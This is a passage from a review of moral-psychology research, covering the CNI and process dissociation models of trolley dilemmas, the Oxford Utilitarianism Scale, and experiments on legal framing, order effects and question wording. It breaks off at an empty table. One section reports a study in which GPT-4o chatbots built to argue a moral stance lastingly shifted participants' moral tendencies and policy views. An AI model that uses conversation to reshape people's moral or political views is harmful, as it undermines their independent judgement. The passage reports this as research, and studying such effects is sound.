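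The extra parameter changes the interpretation of some well-known results. In the second of two 2017 experiments on psychopathy, low scorers had a C of 0.27, an N of 0.36 and an I of 0.59, while high scorers had a C of 0.13, an N of zero and an I of 0.53. In the top row of the table, these figures give an acceptance rate of about 46% for low scorers and 54% for high scorers. High scorers therefore look more utilitarian on the traditional scale, although consequences affected their answers about half as much.

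The results on distraction are harder to reconcile. Conway and Gawronski found that a second task lowered U. In two experiments that used the CNI model, a second task raised I, from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55, and had no significant effect on C or N. But a rise in I should increase D and not change U, so it can't explain the earlier drop in U. C fell slightly in both experiments, from 0.21 to 0.18 and to 0.17, which may be a weak version of that drop or noise.

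Asking people whether they would perform an act, rather than whether it was acceptable, had a larger effect on I, which rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in one experiment and from 0.44 to 0.58 in another. C hardly changed. Researchers who compared only the rates of "utilitarian" answers to these two questions could easily have mistaken a reluctance to act for a change in moral outlook.

Twenty-four dilemmas are too few to estimate the parameters for one person, as Gawronski acknowledged in an online discussion of *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*. A later set of 48 makes individual estimates possible. Gawronski and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N with this set, but only 0.35 for I. The figures for C and N are roughly double what Kunnari and colleagues found for process dissociation.

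### Do participants see the dilemmas as intended?

The model's most persistent critics are Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin. Their disagreement with its inventors is partly about words. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argue that a bias against harmful action is itself deontological, since "first, do no harm" is a rule about actions and gives a reason to choose the worse outcome. On this view, the I parameter belongs with deontology. Gawronski and colleagues largely agree, but say that following norms and avoiding action are still different patterns, because they lead to opposite choices when a norm requires someone to act. That seems right, so the CNI model splits "deontological" answers into two kinds without showing that only one of them should be called deontological.

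Their objection to the dilemmas is more serious. Stopping a colleague from killing a patient is not the exact reverse of killing one. People probably feel the duty to intervene less strongly than the ban on killing, and intervening has other consequences, such as undermining the colleague's authority. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the gap between N and I measures this difference in strength. This addresses the strength of the norms but not the added consequences, which may affect the estimate of N.

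Baron and Goodwin also noticed that people often gave answers that seemed to make no sense. In the first of the 2017 experiments, participants approved of acting 29% of the time when both the norm and the consequences opposed it, and rejected acting 32% of the time when both favoured it. To find out why, Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people two of the original stories and three new ones, and asked which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. On the original stories, 26% to 40% of answers went against both considerations as the researchers had classified them, but only 4% to 9% did by the participants' own classification. For example, one story asks whether to pay a ransom that will save a journalist but may fund a guerrilla war, and some people thought the relevant rule was never to pay ransoms.

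Gawronski and colleagues answer that the model describes behaviour and makes no claim about conscious thoughts. People can respond as if they followed a norm without being able to name it. They add that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies and that N was above zero in every group except people with high psychopathy scores. When they rechecked the stories, they did find a problem with the ransom one. Changing its norm made no significant difference in six of the eight experiments and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They now advise researchers to drop this story. Dropping it changed whether the result was statistically significant in one of 24 comparisons between groups.

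The good fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model estimates three parameters from only four observed rates. The only prediction left to test is that better consequences raise the rate of acting by the same amount under both norms. In the first 2017 experiment, the average increases were similar, at about 22 percentage points when the norm forbade the act and 19 when it required it. But in a story about police torture, the increases were 49 and 24 points, so the model can fit the averages well even when it fits individual stories badly.

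Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a rejoinder with the same main title, concede that the model fits "pretty well" but argue that a model can fit and still misestimate its parameters. In their example, a health service can give everyone a screening test that saves 1,000 lives, or give a better test to a randomly chosen half of its members and save 1,100. Suppose that half of respondents choose equality and half choose the extra lives when the two conflict, and that nobody makes the senseless choice against both when they agree. Then C is 0.5, N is 1, and I cannot be estimated. When Baron and Goodwin ran an experiment with similar cases, the senseless answers largely disappeared. The critics' best point is therefore that the model estimates I from answers that clear dilemmas rarely produce. The usual tests of a story also require only that its norm shifts answers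 on average, so a minority who read it differently could still distort a comparison between groups.

In 2023 Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer tested a related assumption, that C, N and I are the same in all four types of dilemma. They let participants skip a dilemma, and this third option gave them enough extra data to check the assumption, which failed in their experiments. A single value of N may therefore average over quite different degrees of attention to norms that forbid and norms that require, though this doesn't make the parameters meaningless. Forcing participants to answer also hides which of them would rather abstain.

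Another complaint was that the CNI model puts consequences before norms, though nothing in the data shows that they come in that order. Baron and Goodwin reported that reversing the order could reverse some findings, but they had used variants of process dissociation rather than the CNI model itself. When Gawronski and colleagues reran the comparisons with the CNI model, reversing the order left statistical significance unchanged in 21 of 24 cases and never changed the direction of a difference. Baron and Goodwin now say that the order could matter in principle but has not mattered in most studies so far.

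Several of the critics' replacement stories use a law as the "norm", which is a problem for studying legal framing. In one, a train driver must by law brake for a fallen tree. In another, a doctor considers changing a prescription in a state that bans euthanasia. A participant who follows the norm may think the act is wrong, or may only think that people should obey the law. One participant objected that enforcing the law "goes against what is morally right" if it gets an innocent person convicted. Researchers cannot use N to separate these reasons unless they vary the law and the moral rule independently.

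*Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch, 2022) takes a more direct approach by using new dilemmas based on real events. In one, which closely resembles Dudley and Stephens, three men in a lifeboat must decide whether to kill a seventeen-year-old ship's boy. In some, the deontological option is to act, for example by paying a ransom for hostages. Across two studies with 789 people, participants found these dilemmas more realistic and less absurd than the usual ones. They are useful for checking whether a result depends on scenarios like runaway trolleys, though people may recognise a historical case and remember how it ended.

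### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Process dissociation and the CNI model measure how people respond to sacrificial dilemmas, not the impartial concern for everyone's welfare that Kahane considers central to utilitarianism. Kunnari and colleagues note that U is not associated with the belief that people are obliged to maximise the good.

Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018 to measure that concern as well. People rate nine general statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the scale yields two scores.

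- Impartial beneficence, with five statements, covers the demanding and generous side of utilitarianism. One statement holds that people should care equally about everyone on the planet, and another that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a lot of good elsewhere.
- Instrumental harm, with four statements, covers the willingness to hurt some people for the benefit of others. One statement permits torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

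A consistent act utilitarian should score high on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, but among ordinary people the two scores are only weakly related. People who score high on impartial beneficence tend to have more empathic concern, while those who score high on instrumental harm tend to have more psychopathic traits. Trolley studies mostly measure instrumental harm.

The scale cannot replace the other two methods because it does not separately measure attachment to rules. A low score on instrumental harm may come from a strict rule against hurting the innocent or from indifference to the people the harm would save. The scale also measures agreement with abstract principles, and people who agree that everyone matters equally may not act on that belief.

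### Moving the tendencies with a chatbot

If U and D are separate tendencies, it should be possible to change one without the other. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (April 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues reported trying to do this through conversation. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and programmed one to argue from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones.

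In the first study, 124 people answered the 20 process dissociation dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with either a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot before answering it again, and two weeks after that they answered once more alone. In the deontological chatbot group, average D rose from −0.23 to 0.60 after the discussions and was still 0.37 two weeks later. In the utilitarian chatbot group, average U rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and then fell to 0.44. The scores appear to be standardised, since a raw D cannot be negative. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other tendency.

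The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered without a chatbot.

| Group | D | U |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Deontological chatbot | 0.45 | −0.59 |
| Utilitarian chatbot | −0.28 | 0.62 |

The utilitarian chatbot again raised U and had no significant effect on D. The deontological chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, but also lowered U by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot therefore shifted one tendency independently of the other in both studies, while the deontological chatbot did so only in the first.

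These scores may not be completely independent, because a sufficiently persuasive case for rejecting harm will lower U whatever else it does. The rejection rate in the ordinary dilemmas is (1 − U) × D, so it can never exceed 1 − U. Anna, with a U of 0.40, can reject harm in at most 60% of them. If a chatbot persuades her to reject it in 80%, her U must fall to 0.20 or lower, even if she cares about the victims of inaction as much as before.

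Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but participants faced the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some could have remembered the answers they had settled on with the chatbot. New dilemmas at the final stage would have been a better test.

The researchers also asked everyone in the second study about 11 proposed policies, including legal abortion, the death penalty, compulsory vaccination and a near-total ban on private guns. A statistical analysis linked the rise in D to less willingness to vote for each of the 11 and to lower agreement with 10 of them. It found no such link for the rise in U. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the deontological chatbot made people warier of action. Every proposal was for a new policy, so voting against it meant leaving things as they were, and it would be surprising if one moral principle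 counted against both abortion rights and gun control. Process dissociation counts wariness of action as part of D. The researchers could have used the CNI dilemmas to check whether the chatbot had strengthened people's attachment to rules or mainly their preference for doing nothing.

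## Experiments that put legal questions to people

Asking people whether a killing was a crime, rather than whether it was wrong, may lead them to apply a different rule, want more proof, or hesitate longer before condemning anyone. Most experiments with legal questions study proof and hesitation, using ordinary material such as thefts, dress codes and accidental injuries. Few involve sacrificial dilemmas, so most of their evidence about trolley cases is indirect.

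### Moral and legal judgement in a brain scanner

In *From moral to legal judgment*, Schleim, Spranger and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of lawyers and other academics while they made moral decisions and legal ones. Both kinds of decision activated the regions that neuroscientists associate with moral judgement. According to *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020), these regions are typically active when people think about what others believe and intend.

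Legal decisions produced stronger activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the middle temporal gyrus. Schleim and colleagues concluded that people were consulting more explicit rules and doing more complex work on meaning. Their conclusion is plausible, but they inferred mental processes from active brain regions. The prefrontal region is active in many demanding tasks, so people may simply have found the legal questions harder.

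The lawyers reported less emotional involvement than the other academics in both moral and legal decisions. In another brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the difference in activity between moral and legal decisions depended on whether the person was a lawyer. The researchers attributed this to attention.

These results concern how people decide. They don't show that anyone judged an act differently when the question was a legal one, since brain activity can differ even when the verdicts are the same.

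### How much proof people want

There is better evidence that a legal setting makes people more cautious about the facts. For *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (2025), Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues gave 5,468 people one short story each and asked for a yes-or-no decision. In the legal stories, people decided whether the main character had done something wrong. In the others, they might decide whether a patient had a disorder. Each story included evidence with a stated strength between 20% and 100%.

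Some participants had to rely on their own sense of how much evidence was enough, while others had to apply a standard of proof from American courts. The civil standard is "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers take to mean anything over 50%. The criminal standard is "beyond a reasonable doubt", which they usually put at about 90%. In a separate laboratory task, 72 people used the same standards to decide whether dots on a screen were moving together.

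The table shows how strong the evidence had to be before people were as likely to answer yes as no.

| Instruction | Legal stories | Non-legal stories | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 36% | 52% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 83% | 66% | 71% |

People wanted more evidence in the legal stories than in the non-legal ones under every instruction, by about 14 points on average.

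Part of this gap came from the wording. In a medical story, the percentage was the chance that the patient's DNA indicated the disorder. In a legal story, it was the chance that the DNA at the scene was Mark's, and participants still had to decide whether Mark had done it. When Hartsough and colleagues rewrote the legal stories to remove that step, people became less strict, but a gap remained. Telling participants that the case was civil didn't make them more lenient, so imagining a criminal trial probably doesn't explain why they were strict about the civil standard.

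Another experiment tested whether people were worried about the consequences for the accused. The researchers made the non-legal stories as long as the legal ones and stated the consequence of answering yes, such as losing $10,000 or $100,000, or one or ten years of imprisonment or incapacity. The legal threshold was still about 13 points higher. The size of the consequence made almost no difference, although a separate group rated the larger consequences as much more severe than the smaller ones. People even wanted more evidence for a $10,000 legal penalty than for a $1,000,000 loss in some other settings.

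That result is strange if people were weighing the harm of mistakes. Suppose a mistaken yes does harm F and a mistaken no does harm M. Saying yes does less expected harm once the probability that it is correct exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a mistaken yes is ten times as bad, as in William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, the threshold is 91%. A tenfold increase in the harm of a mistaken yes should therefore have had a large effect, but it had almost none.

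But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the legal setting, because it stated only the harm of saying yes. Failing to treat a sick patient and failing to convict a thief are different mistakes, and M may have differed between the stories. The 36% threshold in the non-legal stories would make sense for someone who thought a missed case was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a reasonable attitude to a disease. Hartsough and colleagues similarly suggest that a yes in a medical story may benefit the patient, whereas a conviction rarely benefits the defendant.

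### Asking about a rule and asking about the facts

People also become more lenient when they have to say that someone broke a rule, even if the rule depends only on visible facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with four invented codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in the case of school meals. None of the features required guessing anyone's intentions, though some were matters of degree, such as whether a dog was large.

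The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and obtained 20 judgements of each item in each of two conditions.

- In the descriptive condition, people saw the item and said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't know that there was a rule. If someone ticked any of the features, the researchers counted that as a violation.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item violated it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

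The two procedures should logically give the same result, but the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between them. Ignoring direction, the average difference per item was about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. With direction included, the factual questions implied more violations in all four settings, by less than 8 points for clothes and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

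The two conditions differed more often in doubtful cases. Their results were significantly different for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of the meals on which people in the descriptive condition had disagreed substantially. People who knew about the rule leaned consistently towards finding no violation. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this, because people who were merely unsure what counts as a large dog should have been equally unsure in both conditions.

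Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. People who know the rule also know the setting, and an outfit may seem more revealing in an office than at a party. A third group therefore answered the factual questions after learning, for example, that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the direct verdicts, and for meals and dogs the extra information made no significant difference. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated the rule, also made no difference. It didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features, whereas in an older jury study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, jurors convicted less often if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the crime.

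Some of the gap may still come from the scoring. In the descriptive condition, ticking any one of three features counted as a violation. If people wrongly tick an absent feature one time in ten, they will tick at least one of three absent features 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), whereas a single question about the rule leaves only one chance for error. Scoring alone would not explain why people in the normative condition also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But they were ticking features as reasons for a verdict, and someone who had just found no violation had little reason to tick any. A cleaner experiment would have asked both groups the three factual questions in the same way and told only one group about the rule.

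The researchers' explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Wrongly finding a violation could harm the dog's owner, while wrongly calling the dog large would only misdescribe it. Hartsough and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about convictions. Neither team showed that concern about harm caused the caution, and the stated costs in the Hartsough experiment had almost no effect.

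Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of answers. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the pictures and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Each model learned to predict the answers in its training data rather than to converse like a chatbot. The researchers tested the models on new items for which people had directly judged whether the rule was broken. The models trained on factual answers were less accurate and predicted too many violations in all four settings.

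The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to the larger model BERT improved accuracy by about 2% when both models learned from factual answers. Keeping the smaller model but training it on direct verdicts instead improved accuracy by about 5.5%.

Calling the first set of models mistaken assumes that the direct verdicts are correct. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such systems are supposed to reproduce human judgement. They leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule. A school that wanted its sugar limit enforced strictly might prefer the model trained on factual answers.

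This caution makes verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas hard to interpret. If people are reluctant to say that someone broke a rule, more of them will acquit the person who pulled the lever. A researcher who scores acquittals as utilitarian answers would then find that a legal frame makes people more utilitarian, even though they might not approve of the sacrifice any more than before. Caution could also have the opposite effect. If the accused had to prove that pulling the lever was the only way to save the five, people who wanted more proof would convict more often.

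### What legal training changes

Hartsough and Balagopalan both studied laypeople, but a legal question may affect legal professionals differently. Baez and colleagues compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. On average, the judges had worked in criminal law for 19 years and the attorneys for 13.

All the participants read short stories in which one character harmed another, deliberately in half of the stories and accidentally in the rest. Half of the participants read plain descriptions of the injuries and half read gruesome ones. All of them then rated from 1 to 9 how wrong the action was, how much punishment it deserved and how severe the harm was.

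Gruesome language led the untrained group to rate the actions as morally worse but had no significant effect on the judges or attorneys. Similarly, signs of physical arousal in heart recordings from 86 of the participants helped predict moral ratings only in the untrained group. The judges and attorneys also assigned less punishment to accidental harm than the untrained group did, while all three groups punished deliberate harm about equally.

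Baez and colleagues conclude that legal expertise weakens some biases, and their results on gruesome language support this. But intention affected the judges' and attorneys' ratings of severity more than the untrained group's. The deliberate and accidental harms in the stories were equally serious, so an unbiased reader should have rated them the same, but all three groups rated deliberate harm as more severe. The judges and attorneys rated deliberate harm about as highly as the untrained group did but gave accidental harm lower ratings. They may be so used to considering intention when deciding punishment, as the law requires, that it also affects how they see the injury.

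The comparison is also weak because the untrained participants came from the general community and had mixed levels of education, so the differences could reflect schooling or the kind of person who goes into criminal law. The questions were about wrongness, punishment and harm rather than guilt under a particular law, so although the experiment provides evidence about lawyers, it does not show how a legal question affects people's answers.

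Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Like the public, the judges were divided along cultural lines over issues such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. The public's interpretations of the statutes varied with their cultural values, but those of the judges and lawyers did not. The students showed only slightly less cultural bias than the public. This suggests that professional experience matters more than the first years of legal education, though people with strong biases may also be less likely to stay in the profession.

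The protection seemed to extend only to decisions that involve legal reasoning. Judges still had political opinions, but they could keep them out of their reading of a statute. If the same is true of moral opinions, a legal frame should reduce the influence of personal morality on verdicts more among lawyers than among laypeople. A lawyer who approves of pulling the lever might still convict under a statute that allows no defence, while a layperson who shares that view might read the statute in a way that spares the operator. Kahan and colleagues did not test this, since their problems were about cultural conflicts, not sacrificing one person to save others.

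### How the law affects moral answers

Several experiments suggest that the law affects people's moral answers, which makes those answers harder to compare with legal ones. In *It's not right but it's permitted* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2017), 660 people judged sacrificial dilemmas in which an agent could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a larger one. Each person saw the same dilemma in three versions. One stated that the act was legal, another that it was illegal and carried a four-year prison sentence, and the third didn't mention the law. All the questions were moral, such as whether the act was wrong or whether the agent should do it.

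On a seven-point scale, people condemned the act about one point more when it was illegal than when it was legal. The average rating was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law went unmentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal. The effect on whether people called the act impermissible was roughly twice as large as the effect on their other answers, perhaps because "permissible" can mean "allowed by law".

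These figures call for caution. Participants saw three copies of a story that differed only in its legal status, so they could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. The prison sentence also changed the consequences for the agent, which even a utilitarian would take into account. When Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant, the difference between the illegal and unspecified versions was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the difference between the legal and unspecified versions was not significant (p = 0.29). The special effect on permissibility also disappeared in this analysis. The size of the law's influence may therefore depend heavily on the choice of dilemma.

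*The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* similarly found that participants rated ethically dubious behaviour as more moral when legislation permitted it. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Huang (2019) found that the presence of the law could influence people's moral intuitions about a driverless car's choice to sacrifice its passenger to save more people. Huang, quoted in Columbia Law School's *Students Assist Professor Bert Huang in Empirical Study of Law*, asks whether the intuitions that researchers observe already reflect people's vague impressions of what the law expects. If they do, a participant asked only whether pulling the lever is wrong may already be thinking about prison.

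Legal institutions may also have slower effects. Dari-Mattiacci and Fabbri (2023), in *How Institutions Shape Morality*, studied a land reform in rural Benin that the government had introduced as a randomised trial. Families had previously held land under informal and collective arrangements (Fabbri, 2021, *Property Rights and Prosocial Behavior*). The reform registered individual rights that people could sell, borrow against and defend in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Fabbri found that exposure to the new property rights had made people more utilitarian in their responses to moral dilemmas. Engel and colleagues describe this as a greater readiness to apply a utilitarian calculus to a trolley problem.

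Because the trial allocated the reform at random, earlier differences between the places that did and did not receive it are unlikely to explain the result. It is much harder to tell which part of the reform was responsible. Secure ownership may have changed people's incomes, their dealings with strangers or their contact with officials, and any of these could affect how they think about trade-offs. A change in the law may also do little until people can reach a court or a market. In Fabbri's own study of cooperation and trust, both had risen substantially seven years after the reform, but only in villages with paved roads, where people could make use of institutions.

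"More utilitarian" here describes only people's answers, not their concern for everyone's welfare. The trial also changed the law people lived under while keeping the question they answered the same, so it is not evidence about what happens when a researcher asks people for a verdict.

### Lay jurors and the lifeboat

No published experiment seems to have given everyone the same sacrificial dilemma and asked half of them whether the act was wrong and the other half whether the person was guilty, though there may be one in the large literature on mock juries. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal varied the law but asked only moral questions. The closest experiments that asked for verdicts had no comparable group answering a moral question.

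In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), researchers at University College London and the Open University tested whether the order of two cases affects how people decide them. In one study, about 200 British adults acted as jurors in two modern versions of Dudley and Stephens. Both involve a captain, a mate and an apprentice starving in a lifeboat. In the first version, the captain and mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice and attack him while he sleeps. In the second, all three agree to draw lots, the captain loses, and he allows the others to kill him. In both versions, the two survivors eat the dead man and a ship rescues them six days later.

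Participants learned about a defence called duress of circumstances. Their instructions were to convict if they were sure that the sailors had not reasonably feared death or serious injury, or that a sober person of reasonable firmness would not have acted as the sailors did, and otherwise to acquit. These instructions were more generous to the sailors than the ruling in the actual case.

Of the people who saw the apprentice's case first, 71% convicted, compared with 37% of those who saw the captain's case first. One man dies and two survive in either version, so the number of lives saved can't explain the difference. The drawing of lots probably mattered, as it did to Justice Baldwin in Holmes, but the captain also consented and the apprentice did not, so the study can't separate the effect of fair selection from that of consent. The usual scoring would count an acquittal in either version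 as the utilitarian answer, which would make the jurors appear far more utilitarian about the captain than about the apprentice.

The verdicts also depended on whether people had already judged another case. When jurors considered the apprentice's case after the captain's, the conviction rate rose from 71% to 82%, a change just short of statistical significance. A second study with 300 people found a larger rise, from 71% to 92%. The researchers suspected that the captain's case had drawn attention to a fairer way of choosing a victim. To test this, they had a prosecutor tell another group that the sailors could have drawn lots. That group's conviction rate was 75%, not significantly higher than the original 71%. Apparently, hearing about a fair procedure has less effect than having just judged a case in which the sailors used one.

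Participants in the second study also rated how reasonable the killing was, from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable). The captain's killing received an average of 3.9, slightly below the midpoint, yet 57% of the jurors acquitted. These results can be consistent, because jurors were instructed to acquit if the sailors might have been acting reasonably. A burden of proof can therefore produce acquittals even when jurors don't much approve of the act.

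Another study in the series asked people to rule on a case as a judge and then rate its acceptability. A hospital patient wanted to kill himself on the premises so that his organs could save two people, and the judge had to decide whether this would be lawful. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, people who saw his case first rated the acceptability of his application at 58 out of 100 on average, and 62% granted it. Among people who had already considered a patient with depression, the average rating was 43 and 39% granted the application. Rulings and ratings moved together, possibly because lay judges mostly rule according to what they find acceptable. The ratings may also have followed from the rulings, since each person gave the rating immediately after ruling.

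Asking a separate group only a moral question would help distinguish these possibilities, provided both groups learned the same facts about the law. Without that group, we can't tell from the lifeboat verdicts how many jurors who acquitted the captain's killers thought killing him was right, or how many who convicted the apprentice's killers would have excused them if they hadn't been asked about guilt.

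## Experiments that change the story or the question within a dilemma put to people

People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas change a good deal even when nobody mentions the law. A legal question that shifts answers by ten percentage points is less impressive if showing people a second dilemma can shift them as far. Some changes to the story or question seem to affect what people think of the act, while others may only affect which question they think they are answering.

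### From the lever to the push

The largest comparison of the standard cases is *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). It analysed the answers of 70,000 website visitors who said what "the man in blue" should do in the switch case, the footbridge case and Thomson's loop, where the one man's body stops the trolley. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country.

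The percentages themselves are less reliable. Visitors chose to take part, and roughly a third of them were young, college-educated men. Acceptance of footbridge-style killings has also risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990, so a young sample will look unusually willing to push. Everyone answered all three cases in random order, and one answer can influence the next.

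The footbridge case differs from the switch case in several ways, and Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. Their 27,502 participants came from 45 countries. Each rated one trolley case, and then a matching story about a speedboat, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

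- To test intention, they compared the ordinary switch case with a footbridge where a switch drops the man onto the track. Both acts need only a switch, but only the second uses the man to stop the trolley. Acceptability was lower in the second case by 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the group of countries.
- To test personal force, they compared dropping the man by a switch with pushing him off with a pole. The pole lowered acceptability by 0.6 to 1.1 points.
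- Pushing him by hand instead of with a pole made no detectable difference.

In Western countries, using the man as a means mattered more when the agent also had to push him. The evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive in Eastern countries.

These figures leave out 81% of the participants, many of them because they already knew dilemmas of this kind. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, the effect of intention fell from 0.41–0.70 standard deviations to 0.17–0.40, but it remained in every group of countries. Since every participant answered the same question, these differences come from the story and not from the wording of the question.

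The overall level of acceptance is harder to interpret. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifices less often in countries where friends are hard to replace, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Earlier research had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Where friends are hard to replace, people may therefore hide their approval of these sacrifices or stop approving of them, and a survey can't easily tell which.

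### Two cases side by side

Showing people the lever and push cases together makes them less willing to pull the lever. Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, found that answers to the two cases then converge to a significant extent on refusing both, because people's intuition in favour of diverting the trolley is weaker than their intuition against pushing. In related experiments, however, people became much more willing to accept killings when they considered them alongside choices about whether to rescue more people or fewer.

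Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report a similar asymmetry for order, which changes judgements of the switch case more than judgements of the footbridge case. People are also more likely to treat the two cases as morally equivalent if they see the footbridge case first. One explanation is that someone who has just rejected pushing the man settles on "don't kill" as the reason, and then feels bound to apply it to pulling the lever. They could keep both intuitions by appealing to the doctrine of double effect, but few people can state it unprompted.

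In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) tested what happens when people must choose between two rescues that each sacrifice one person. They recruited 300 people online and split them into three groups. The first group could use a switch to divert a runaway boxcar, saving three workmen and killing one. The second could use a switch to open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of the boxcar, saving five. The third faced both emergencies at once and had time to use only one switch.

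In the separate groups, 75.5% would divert the boxcar and 41% would drop the man. When both options were available, only 18.1% would divert the boxcar, while 45% would drop the man and 37.2% would do nothing.

Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% requires no change of mind. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible will divert the boxcar when that is the only option and drop the man when doing so saves two more. A fairer estimate of how far views changed assumes that everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar. The results from the separate groups then imply that 41% would be willing to do either, 34.5% would only divert and 24.5% would do neither. If people's views stayed fixed when they faced both emergencies, these would also be the shares who dropped the man, diverted the boxcar and did nothing. The table compares these expected shares with the actual ones,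 and does the same for a second experiment that asked some people what they would do and others what they should do.

| Choice when facing both | First experiment, expected → actual | Second, "would" | Second, "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the man | 41% → 45% | 41% → 43% | 38% → 46% |
| Divert the boxcar | 35% → 18% | 46% → 23% | 35% → 19% |
| Do nothing | 25% → 37% | 13% → 35% | 27% → 36% |

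In each comparison, only about half as many people as expected chose diverting. Most of the difference went to doing nothing, though in the "should" version almost as much went to dropping the man. So the comparison seems to change some people's minds about the lever, but the shift is about 16 to 23 points, not 57.

Doing nothing was not a very firm choice either. In the second experiment, 62 people did nothing. When asked to choose again without that option, 37 of them dropped the man and 20 diverted the boxcar. In a third experiment, separate groups rated the morality of diverting the boxcar at 6.0 out of 10 and of dropping the man at 5.0. People who compared the two acts directly slightly favoured dropping the man, by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. But dropping him saved more lives, so this doesn't show that anyone would prefer it if both acts saved the same number.

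The question's wording stayed the same in the first experiment, so misreading is an unlikely cause. A better explanation is that many people have no settled view about the lever. The lifeboat jurors behaved similarly, convicting more often after judging another case. If researchers give the same people a moral version of a dilemma and then a legal one, they may therefore mistake an order effect for an effect of the law.

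### "Acceptable", "should" and "would"

The second experiment by Barak-Corren and Bazerman also gives some idea of how much it matters whether people are asked what they "would" or "should" do. Among people who saw only the diverting case, 87.5% said they would pull the switch, but 73% said they should. For the trapdoor, the figures were 41.4% and 38.4%.

The gap of 14.5 points is suggestive at best. The two sets of answers came from separate samples, with average ages of about 30 and 37, so the verb was not the only difference. The verb's effect on how often people did nothing fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The researchers had added the "should" version because a person might think "I should drop the man" but be unable to do it. Instead, more people were willing to act than thought they should.

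This need not be a moral failing, because someone who thinks that diverting is permissible but optional can say "I would" and deny that they should. The experiments with the CNI model found that people leaned more towards inaction when asked whether they would act than when asked whether acting was acceptable. Both results make sense if "acceptable" is the easiest standard to meet, "should" is the hardest and "would" falls between them. None of these experiments tested all three wordings, so this ordering is a guess.

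If this is right, these differences come mainly from how people read the question. A person's answer could change from yes to no while their view of pulling the lever stayed the same. This is a reason not to compare the percentages from Awad and colleagues, who asked what someone should do, with the ratings of moral acceptability from Bago and colleagues.

### Deciding for oneself and advising someone else

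Asking people to advise someone else changes a dilemma more than replacing a verb does, because it changes who would do the killing. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level*, gave dilemmas to 768 male students at three Chinese universities and obtained 752 usable replies. Half of the students imagined facing the decision themselves, and the other half advised a "Mr. Zhang". The dilemma was either the switch case or the footbridge case, with either five or fifteen people in danger. Each student answered only one version, on a scale from 1 (do nothing) to 6 (act).

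| Case | People saved | Deciding for oneself | Advising Mr. Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
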